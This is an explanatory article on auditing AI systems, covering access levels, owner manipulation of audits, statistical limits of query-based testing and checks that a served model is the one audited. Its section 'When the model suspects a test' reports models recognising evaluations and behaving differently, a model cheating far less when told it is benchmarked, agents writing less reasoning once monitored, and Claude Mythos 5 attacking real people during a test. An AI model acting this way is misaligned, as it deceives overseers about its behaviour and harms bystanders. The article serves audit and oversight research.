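# Access levels for AI audits: what an auditor can verify without trusting the model's owner

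## What are the levels of access, and what might an owner misrepresent?

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system against criteria set beforehand, such as a law, an industry standard or the developer's own claims. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of auditor. Internal auditors belong to the organisation they examine. External auditors are independent but work under contract to it. Third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profit groups, are not hired by it. Some audits are now compulsory. Since 2023, New York City has barred employers from using automated hiring tools that have not had a bias audit within the past year, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires annual independent audits of the largest online platforms.

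Unless a law or contract settles the matter, the company or agency that controls the model (the owner) decides what the auditor can see. In 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that they had seven questions, all agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the researchers' report.

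### A lender and its credit model

Most of the difficulties arise even with a much simpler system. For example, a lender's credit-scoring model might approve 60% of applicants from group A and 50% from group B, and the lender might say that income explains the difference.

Researchers call a difference of this kind the demographic parity gap. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, define it as one probability minus another:

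gap = P(approved, given group A) − P(approved, given group B) = 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10

The gap is defined over the whole population of applicants, but an auditor can only estimate it from a sample. The auditor passes the model if the absolute value of the estimate is within some tolerance.

The lender's remark about income is a separate claim, which an auditor cannot check from the two approval rates alone. Suppose the model approves 80% of high earners and 30% of low earners, whatever their group. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B are high earners, the approval rates are 60% and 50%, and income explains the whole gap, as the lender claims. But suppose half of each group are high earners, and the model approves 85% of high earners and 35% of low earners in group A, against 75% and 25% in group B. The approval rates are again 60% and 50%, but income explains none of the gap. This can happen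 even if the model never receives group membership as an input. For example, if the two groups live in different districts, the model can disadvantage one group by giving lower scores to applicants from certain postcodes.

So the auditor wants to know how large the gap really is, whether postcode stands in for group membership, and whether the audited model is the one used to decide real applications.

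### Why the owner's explanation is weak evidence

The easiest thing an auditor can do is ask the lender why the model refused a particular applicant. The lender usually answers with either a feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to the decision, or a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have reversed it, such as an extra €10,000 of income. A separate program produces both kinds of explanation after the model has decided.

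*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as a developer debugging a model, from adversarial ones, where the giver and receiver of the explanation have opposing interests. For example, a bank that refuses a loan can foresee that the applicant may use the explanation to contest the decision, so it has no incentive to give a revealing one.

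The bank's motive matters because there is no single correct explanation to hold it to. For a complicated model, there is no mathematically unique way to divide a refusal between low income and postcode, so every explanation program relies on its own assumptions. Each program also has settings to adjust, and some compare the applicant with a reference dataset that the owner can pick. Bordt and colleagues ran four explanation programs on the same decision by the same model and got markedly different rankings of the inputs. They also found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every individual in the German Credit dataset, a standard test collection with 20 facts about each borrower.

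The owner also chooses the model. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues compared two quite different kinds of model that agreed on 94% of their predictions. Even for a patient on whom the two models agreed, their attributions differed. A lender with several roughly equally accurate models could deploy the one whose explanations look best.

An owner can also mislead by choosing which true explanation to show. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) give a fictional example in which Bob, a lender, refuses Alice a loan. He tells her, truthfully, that she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have got it had she been a man. Bob had stated a preference for explanations that change the fewest facts, so by his own rule he should have given her the second one.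 Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking as giving any explanation other than the one that ranks first under the owner's rule. They found that an auditor often cannot detect it, even with full access to the procedure that generates the explanations, because the ordinary variation among valid explanations tends to exceed the effect of cherry-picking. Owners who reveal the ranking rule only after looking at the candidate explanations can also pick a respectable rule that ranks their favoured explanation first.

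Owners can also engineer explanations to look innocent, which researchers call fairwashing. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes work in which two widely used explanation tools consistently gave apparently fair explanations for a model that discriminated.

The explanation of a language model's answer often comes from the model itself, and it can be misleading even if no one at the company intends that. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) includes a question about two candidates for an engineering job, Helen, who did badly on the maths questions, and John, who did well. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered that John was the one who was good at maths. Its answer depended on gender, qualifications and the framing of the question, but in its explanation, gender and qualifications had zero importance.

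Bordt and colleagues accept that such explanations can be useful where interests align. But the lender's auditor needs to test the claim that "income explains it", which requires access to something other than the lender's word.

### The levels of access

A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes while processing an input. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes as an input, an activation or a weight changes. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small dataset.

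*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software testing and adds two categories of its own. With *black-box access*, the auditor can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. The lender's auditor could submit invented applications and note which ones the model approves. *Grey-box access* adds some limited internal information, such as selected activations or output probabilities. The auditor might then see that a refused applicant scored just below the cut-off. *White-box access* gives the auditor full access to the model, including its weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it.

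*De facto white-box access* lets the auditor run any analysis on the model's internals through an interface but not copy the weights. Casper and colleagues class it as grey-box access very close to white-box, and the auditor can run almost all the same tests as with full white-box access. *Outside-the-box access* covers information about how the owner built and uses the model, including training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and internal test results. At the lender, this would include the past loan records used to train the model and any memo about whether to use postcode.

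The table condenses Casper and colleagues' list of the techniques each kind of access allows. An "attack" here is a search for inputs that make the model fail.

| Technique | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets, and attacks by hand or by repeated queries | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Attacks that use output probabilities | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
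| Attacks that use gradients or alter activations | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Study of the model's internal mechanisms | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Fine-tuning | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Review of methods, training data and source code | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Copying the weights | no | no | no | yes | no |

Outside-the-box access, in the last column, is a separate dimension from access to the model, not a higher level of it. An auditor can have extensive access of one kind and none of the other. Someone who has every file in the lender's archive but can't query the model can't run a single test application through it, and someone who has only the weights can't tell from them which loan records the lender left out of the training data, or why. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the same division, treating black-, grey- and white-box access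 as cumulative and outside-the-box access as separate.

Cen and Alur instead classify access by what the auditor examines: the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its structure without the weights) or the trained model. They argue that the same data or training procedure can produce many models that behave differently, so only the trained model gives firm evidence of how the system acts, and documents cannot replace it. The trained model reveals little, however, about its makers' intentions or care. They conclude that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit and that auditors should get more where the question demands it, though full access to the whole development process is often unnecessary. Casper and colleagues put more emphasis on how much less thoroughly an auditor can examine a system through queries alone.

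The labels are not standard. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes it as grey-box, and Brundage and colleagues class it as outside-the-box if the auditor can customise it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, uses grey-box for access to logs and prompts but not the model's internals, and includes the training data in white-box. "Grey-box access" could therefore mean access to output probabilities or to server logs, so a list of what the auditor could do is more informative than the label.

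External auditors usually have less access than the company's own staff, though they have more reason to doubt the owner. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), external researchers often have only black-box access, while a company's internal teams may see everything.

### Five things an owner can misrepresent

An owner can misrepresent the reasons for a decision, the behaviour auditors see, which model is being tested, the data and records, and whether other models or uses exist. The lender's story about income is a claim about its reasons. The other four concern the evidence an auditor would use to check that story.

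*Behaviour.* *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) defines audit manipulation as a platform deliberately altering its answers to a regulator while leaving its answers to other users unchanged. For example, the lender could spot the auditor's test applications and approve a few extra ones from group B. Cen and Alur see an advantage in auditing AI systems because, unlike human recruiters who know someone is watching, they will behave under audit as they do in practice. That holds only if the owner passes the auditor's queries to the real model and returns its real answers.

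Something similar happened when Japanese regulators were looking for scam advertisements in Meta's Ad Library, a public search tool. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators searched for, run the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the advertisements in Japan before the regulators could find them. Godinot and colleagues note that this spared Meta the cost of checking its advertisements systematically.

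*Identity.* The answers are genuine, but they come from a different model. The lender might connect the auditor to a milder version of its scoring model and keep the original for customers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) points out that when a platform controls both the system and the interface for auditing it, the audit shows only that the interface complies. The mismatch can also have a mundane cause. Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of political polarisation. Brundage and colleagues report that AI companies sometimes substitute weaker or compressed models when their servers are overloaded, without telling the evaluators.

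*Data and records.* A lender can mislead an auditor by leaving out records, even if every record it shares is authentic. If it approved 500 of 1,000 applications from group B but left 167 of the refusals out of the file, group B's approval rate would appear to be 60% instead of 50%, and the gap would disappear. Godinot and colleagues cite research showing that owners can fake fairness by biasing a sample in this way. They also cite a case in which errors in data shared by a company undermined published academic work.

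*Other models or uses.* The lender might run a second model that screens out applicants before the scoring model sees them, or also use the scores to set interest rates. An auditor could not detect either practice by inspecting the scoring model. The equivalents at AI companies are systems that only staff can use and training runs that outsiders don't know about. According to Brundage and colleagues, an audit that lasts a few weeks and relies mostly on queries cannot detect undisclosed systems.

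### Honest error and deliberate deception

Any of these could be an honest mistake. The lender's staff may never have checked postcode, and so believe that income explains the gap. The file of past applications may be missing refusals because an old database dropped them. If the mistakes are honest, the auditor can rely on the owner's help, start from its documents and redo the calculations on a fresh sample. A deceptive owner will have prepared the documents, the sample and perhaps the answers to survive that check, so the auditor needs evidence that the owner could not shape, or could not shape without a serious risk of detection.

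Financial auditors have long treated error and fraud separately. The IAASB (2025), the international body that writes their standards, has a standard devoted to the auditor's responsibilities for fraud, which it revised in July 2025 after concern about how auditors handle fraud. Brundage and colleagues note that financial audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud. They want AI auditors either to state openly which kinds of deception their audits leave out, or to have unusually deep access and test intensively, with strong penalties for misrepresentation. In their scheme, shorter audits can find mistakes and sloppiness, but catching most concealment takes white-box access to all of a company's models and years of oversight.

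Goyal and colleagues measured the difference on a small scale by training small neural networks to audit simulated yes-or-no decision models. They varied how many queries each network could use and how much of the model it could access. For estimating the gap between two groups, more queries helped more than access to the internals. With reasonably large auditing networks, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The other task was to detect an owner who answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditing network given only the yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however many queries it had, but it improved when given access to the model's raw score and activations.

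These models took five inputs each and learned from synthetic data, so the figures will not carry over to a real lender. The simulated owner also cheated in a fairly simple way. It replaced the model's response to one applicant with its complete response to another, including the activations, and never fabricated activations. Goyal and colleagues expect fabricating them to be harder than flipping an answer, but they do not rule it out. An auditor would need a capable test and many samples to catch it.

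## What can an auditor establish from queries alone?

An auditor who can only send applications to the lender's model and read its decisions can learn a lot. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car, where the tester finds out how the car behaves in a collision without inspecting every component.

Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum because a trained model gives firm evidence of its own behaviour, and also for practical reasons. The auditor chooses the inputs, so it can test cases that have never come up, and can do so before the lender starts using the model. The test does not depend on the type of model, so the auditor can keep using it if the lender replaces a simple scorecard with a neural network. And because the lender shows only its model's outputs, it has less reason to worry about its trade secrets.

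For some audits, Cen and Alur doubt that an auditor needs more than queries. New York's law on hiring tools, for example, concerns how often a tool selects people from each group. An auditor who knows the mix of applicants can measure those rates with queries, no matter how the tool works inside.

### Measuring the gap

Suppose the auditor submits a random sample of 1,000 real applications from each group, and the model approves 600 from group A and 500 from group B. The estimated gap is 10 points, but another sample would give a slightly different figure. The standard 95% margin of error for the difference between two approval rates is

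margin = 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.043

or about 4.3 points. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the true gap is between 5.7 and 14.3 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many queries. A margin of one point would take almost 19,000 applications per group.

A sample of 1,000 applications per group is enough to show a gap, but may not be enough to show whether the lender complies with a rule. One common rule, used by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission for hiring, requires the less favoured group's rate to be at least 80% of the other group's. The lender's ratio in the sample is 0.50 / 0.60, or 83%, but the 95% range runs from about 77% to 90%, so the true ratio could be below 80%.

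Whether the lender passes then depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the auditor presumes compliance, it needs strong evidence that the ratio is below 80%, which it lacks, so the lender passes. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the lender needs strong evidence that the ratio is above 80%, and it fails on the same data. Cen and Alur point out that this choice also affects how much owners cooperate. Under a presumption of compliance, a lender has no reason to offer more data, since it can only help the auditor's case. They criticise New York's rules for requiring "statistically significant" audits without specifying which presumption applies. A significance test can reject a presumption but can't confirm one, so a fair tool might never produce a significant result.

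Queries can also test the lender's claim that income explains the gap. If the claim is true, the model should approve high earners from both groups at the same rate. In the version of the example where income explains nothing, the model approves 85% of high earners in group A and 75% in group B. With 500 high earners from each group, the margin of error on that 10-point difference is about 4.9 points, so the auditor could tell the two versions apart.

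To find out whether postcode affects a lender's decisions, the auditor can send the model each application twice, changing only the postcode. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, any change in the decision must be due to the postcode. This test does not rely on the lender's explanation of its model.

### Rare failures

Queries are much less informative about failures that happen only occasionally. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a language model gives dangerous instructions, and sends it n independent queries without seeing a single failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that the auditor can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time:

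(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 3,000 clean queries, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. For a service that handles a million conversations a day, that would be 1,000 failures a day. The auditor would need three million clean queries to lower this bound to one in a million. But a single failure is enough to show that the model can fail.

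The bound also applies only to the kind of query the auditor sampled. An auditor learns little about how the model responds in Zulu from 3,000 typical questions in English, or about how it handles self-employed loan applicants from 3,000 applications by salaried employees. Rewording the same question 3,000 times also doesn't produce 3,000 independent queries.

Deliberate misuse is a particular problem because a determined user doesn't choose prompts at random. A prompt that would turn up once in ten million ordinary conversations is still dangerous if someone can find it and publish it. Auditors can search for such prompts too, and Cen and Alur note that choosing each query based on earlier answers makes an audit more likely to catch a violation. But the results of a targeted search are not a random sample of ordinary use, so the auditor can't use them in the 3/n formula to estimate how often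 customers will see a failure.

### When the owner recognises the audit

All these calculations assume that the auditor gets the same answers as a customer. Cen and Alur's view that AI systems behave under audit as they do in practice depends on the same assumption. They partly concede this at the end of their paper, where they list a further concern, ensuring that audit evidence reflects the deployed system.

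Suppose the lender recognises the auditor's account and approves one in five of the group B applicants it would otherwise have refused. The auditor sees a 60% approval rate in both groups and estimates a gap of zero, with a margin of error of about 4.3 points. Sending ten times as many applications would cut the margin to 1.4 points, but this would only make the auditor more confident in the same wrong estimate, because real customers still face a gap of 10 points. A clean run of 3,000 queries is equally misleading if the owner has put an extra filter on the auditor's account.

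A model's owner can often tell when it is being audited. Under European law, platforms usually meet their audit obligations through a dedicated audit API, an interface through which the auditor's software sends queries. Even on an ordinary account, a lender would notice thousands of applications in an afternoon, or pairs of applications that differ only in postcode. It could then return the same decision for both applications in a pair.

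Garcia Bourrée and three co-authors prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor who has only the answers to its queries cannot detect whether the owner has manipulated them. The owner knows which queries it has received and what the auditor will calculate from the answers. If the real answers would fail, the owner can look for a set that would pass and send that instead, making the answers consistent enough to look like those of a naturally fair model. If no passing set exists, every possible model would fail on those queries, so the test could never clear a fair lender.

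The proof assumes that the owner sees all the queries before choosing its answers, and that the auditor has nothing to compare those answers with. Auditors can try to change both conditions.

### Countermeasures and their costs

An auditor can keep the test questions secret so that the owner can't train the model on them or prepare answers. But an owner that hosts the model can see and save the questions as soon as the auditor sends them. A secret test set therefore loses much of its value after one use, and writing a new one takes time. Secrecy also makes it harder for other researchers to check the auditor's work, or for an honest owner to point out a faulty question. And it doesn't stop an owner from treating queries from the audit account differently from other users' queries.

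Auditors can also pose as customers. Cen and Alur describe "sock puppet" audits, in which researchers write programs that impersonate users of a platform. This works well for a search engine or a chatbot with free accounts. It is much harder with a lender, which will want proof of identity and may check the applicant's credit record. The auditor might have to invent people, which could break the lender's terms or even the law unless a regulator has authorised it. The auditor would also have to submit few enough applications to avoid attention, which would widen the margins of error.

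A third approach is to compare the answers on the audit interface with what real users see. The auditor can collect public pages automatically (scraping) or ask users to donate copies of their results. Scraping can't capture private results such as loan decisions. Donors have to trust the auditor with private information, and they are not a random sample, since people who feel badly treated may be more willing to take part.

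Such comparisons have already exposed problems. Garcia Bourrée and her co-authors report that researchers found significant differences between TikTok's official API and its public interface during the 2024 European Parliament elections. Other researchers found similar inconsistencies in Meta's advertising data. In both cases, the API's output gave no cause for suspicion until someone checked it against another source. An audit using only the API would have misdescribed what users saw, though the differences don't prove that either company meant to mislead anyone.

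### How a second source catches a false answer

A second source rarely matches the first exactly. For example, a public page might show people's names, while the audit API records their gender. If the auditor guesses gender from names, some guesses will be wrong, so even an honest platform will sometimes seem to contradict itself. The auditor has to tell these mistakes apart from manipulation.

Garcia Bourrée and her co-authors solve this by measuring how often the guesses are wrong. In their experiment on a standard collection of census records, guesses from names were right 94.2% of the time. An auditor who checks 127 answers from an honest platform should therefore expect about 7 mismatches (127 × 0.058).

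Now suppose the platform has altered 10% of its answers. A mismatch appears when the auditor guesses correctly about an altered answer, or wrongly about an unaltered one:

P(mismatch) = 0.10 × 0.942 + 0.90 × 0.058 ≈ 0.146

The auditor should now see about 19 mismatches instead of 7. If it reports manipulation at 13 or more, it will usually catch this manipulation and seldom accuse an honest platform. In the experiment itself, the method had a 70% chance of detecting manipulation with only 750 queries, 127 of which were such checks.

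The auditor must work out the error rate itself, for example from a census or survey. If the platform persuaded the auditor that names reveal gender only 85% of the time, the auditor would expect 19 mismatches from an honest platform and see nothing wrong. Garcia Bourrée and her co-authors therefore argue that regulators should never let a platform supply or influence the information used to calibrate the check.

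They also separate the verdict on fairness from the verdict on honesty. An unfair lender may answer the auditor truthfully, and a fair one may send false answers, perhaps to avoid the trouble of a borderline result. Lawmakers might want to treat these cases differently. Comparing sources can also expose a lender that has connected the auditor to a different model, although there are more direct ways to test a model's identity.

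All of this depends on getting a second source that the owner doesn't control. Godinot and colleagues list cases in which researchers waited repeatedly for data that companies had promised or were legally required to share. In some of them, the data never arrived.

### Changes after the audit

An estimate based on honest answers may stop being accurate once the audit is over. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) consider an owner who can change the model afterwards, as long as the new version gives the same answers to the queries the auditor has already sent. They call an audit manipulation-proof if no such change could move the gap far from the auditor's estimate. With random sampling, this takes a number of queries proportional to log|H| / ε², where |H| is the number of different models the owner might be using and ε is the error the auditor will accept. When the owner is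 limited to simple models, a well-chosen query can reveal a lot about the answers to others, and Yan and Zhang's algorithms exploit this. But *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) proves that if a model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, no method of choosing queries does better than random sampling. Such a model could memorise its 2,000 audited decisions and treat everyone else as the owner liked, with little loss of accuracy.

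*Fairness Auditing* (2026) finds that the auditor also faces a trade-off when choosing queries. Estimating today's gap accurately requires a representative sample, but the queries that best restrict how the owner can change the model later may not be representative. In its experiments, the changes owners could make after the audit were much smaller than the theoretical worst case. All three papers study a one-off audit, and repeating the audit at unpredictable times would leave the owner less room to change the model.

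### Inferring the reasons from the outputs

An auditor can establish from a model's outputs that it treats two groups differently, but the reason may remain in dispute. This happened with COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared its scores for thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with what those people did over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. ProPublica also reported that black defendants were more likely to get high scores even after it adjusted for age, sex, criminal history and later offences.

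Rudin, Wang and Coker challenged that last finding in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020). They tried to reconstruct part of the COMPAS formula from the same data and concluded that ProPublica had made assumptions about age that the data contradicted. When they allowed for a more complicated relationship between age and risk score, they found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race, except through age and criminal history. The relationship they found also contradicted the developer's description of how COMPAS used age.

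A mistake about how a score depends on age can look like an effect of race. Suppose a score depends only on age, and is 9 at age 20, 3 at age 40 and 3 at age 60. An analyst who fits a straight line to these scores will predict 8, 5 and 2. The 20-year-olds then score one point higher than predicted, and the 40-year-olds two points lower. If one racial group has more 20-year-olds and the other has more 40-year-olds, the first group's scores will seem unfairly high even after this adjustment for age.

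Rudin and her co-authors did not have the formula either, so their reconstruction is also a hypothesis. It also doesn't invalidate ProPublica's comparison of error rates, which doesn't depend on how COMPAS works inside. Both teams had even less than black-box access, because they had a file of past scores and could not submit new cases. With queries, they could have changed a defendant's age and kept everything else the same, which would have made the dispute about age much easier to settle. The developer could have settled it at once by publishing the formula.

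### When the model suspects a test

An audit of a language model can go wrong even if the owner passes on every query and answer unchanged. Many models can infer from a prompt's content that they are probably being tested, and some then behave differently. Posing as an ordinary customer may hide the auditor from the owner, but the model still receives the same artificial-looking task.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models before their release. Its December 2026 report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, warns that several properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was under evaluation, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote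 in its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before its answer, that evaluators were reading it. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when someone is evaluating them.

The 96% figure is how often the model thought about the possibility, not how often it acted on it. Anthropic's investigators tried to measure the latter by reviewing transcripts of automated audits with tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, they linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made, up from 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much, a gap that cheema (2026) criticizes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

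A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. An auditor who used the version with the line would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating almost fivefold. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

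Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for moved success rates in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the other when it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. So an auditor can't correct for test awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse than the test results.

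An auditor also can't dismiss bad behaviour on the grounds that the model thought the situation wasn't real. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, because the suspicion may have caused it.

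An auditor who sees only final answers may not know that the model suspected anything. Gemini's remark about evaluators appeared in its reasoning text, which companies don't always show to outsiders, and Anthropic's 43% figure came from the model's internals. Reasoning text isn't reliable either. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less of it once they knew a monitor was watching, as 凤凰网 also reports.

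## How can an auditor tell that the model tested is the model in use?

Deeper access lets an auditor draw firmer conclusions about a model, but it doesn't show that the model is the one used for customers. For example, an auditor with a complete copy of a lender's scoring model could prove that postcode has no effect on its scores. If the lender's server runs a different file, that finding may not apply to the applicants it refuses. Queries sent through an audit interface have the same weakness, because the interface may also run a different model.

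### The leaderboard version of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model whose weights anyone can download. In the launch announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Meta said an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

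After users began asking questions, LMArena issued a statement on 8 April, reproduced in Willison (2025), saying that Meta had entered a model customised to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the entry's answers as long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

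The voters had judged real answers from a real model, but the leaderboard didn't show that the score belonged to a model readers couldn't download. The heise online article *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customised entries and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. LMArena could test the downloadable version because Meta had published its weights. If Meta had kept them private, outsiders would have had nothing to compare the entry with.

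### Comparing two sets of outputs

An auditor with a trusted copy of a model, called a reference, can check whether the live service behaves the same way. This is fairly simple for a credit model that always gives the same application the same score. The auditor runs some applications through both and looks for disagreements. But a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two identical copies can answer the same prompt differently, and the auditor has to compare many answers from each.

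*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to do this. The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the reference and the live service, and collects several answers to each prompt. The paper's main experiments used 25 short Wikipedia extracts, which the model had to continue, and as few as ten answers per extract from each source.

Next, the auditor measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are, by counting the share of positions at which they contain the same word or piece of a word. This gives three averages: the similarity among the reference's answers, the similarity among the live service's answers, and the similarity between the two sets. The distance between the sets is

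distance = similarity within reference + similarity within live service − 2 × similarity between them

If the two models are identical, the three averages should be about equal, so the distance will be close to zero. For example, averages of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30 give a distance of 0.30 + 0.33 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.03.

A distance of 0.03 could still be due to chance. To check, the auditor pools both sets of answers to each prompt, splits each pool at random into two new sets, and recalculates the distance. The auditor repeats this 1,000 times to learn what distances to expect from identical models. If only 8 of the 1,000 distances are 0.03 or more, identical models would produce a distance that large less than 1% of the time, and the auditor can report a difference.

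Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered themselves, for example by storing the weights at lower precision (quantisation), which makes a model cheaper to run. With ten answers per prompt, the median chance of detecting an alteration was 77%. In summer 2024 they tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies, each a service offering one of four Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, even though an endpoint failed only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit version. Some differed as much as an entirely different model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and adds that no provider saw the results before publication.

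A difference doesn't show that a company meant to cheat. It may have quantised the model to save money, or set up its software wrongly. Customers had little way of knowing, since only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could affect the answers.

The risk of substitution may be higher with unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that claimed to resell access to well-known models, and 187 academic papers that had used them. The researchers tested 24 endpoints from three of the services, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of questions correctly on a medical exam through the official service, but about 37% through the resellers. The researchers treat a match with a different model as evidence of substitution, not proof. They also warn that an endpoint that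 passes once may use a different model later.

An auditor can watch for later changes by comparing a service's current answers with its earlier ones, which doesn't require a reference copy. Some services also return the probabilities that the model assigned to its words. For these services, the method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) can detect a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning, using a prompt and a response of one token each. Brundage and colleagues argue that such monitoring should run continuously, because changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions are no longer met.

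### What the tests miss

Small changes are hard to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their 8-bit versions, but the classifiers did no better than chance. Gao and colleagues' test had less than a 20% chance of detecting an 8-bit version of a smaller model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) developed a test that takes one answer per prompt from the live service and checks where it ranks among 100 answers from the reference model. It was usually better than Gao and colleagues' test at detecting 4-bit versions, but neither could reliably detect 8-bit versions of two of the three models they tried.

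This may not matter much to an auditor measuring an average, since a model that gives almost the same answers will probably have almost the same approval gap. It matters more for rare behaviour. A model fine-tuned to misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret phrase could pass an identity test that never uses the phrase.

A provider can also send only some requests to the cheaper model. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from its 8-bit version. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, Gao and colleagues' test flagged the mix about as often as it would flag an honest provider's answers.

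Partial substitution is easier to detect if the substitute sometimes gives answers that the real model almost never gives. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, call such an answer a "tell". They look for tells by asking for random numbers, because each model has its own biases when it tries to be random. If a share ε of requests goes to the substitute, which gives a tell with probability q, the chance of seeing at least one in m queries is

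P(at least one tell) = 1 − (1 − εq)ᵐ

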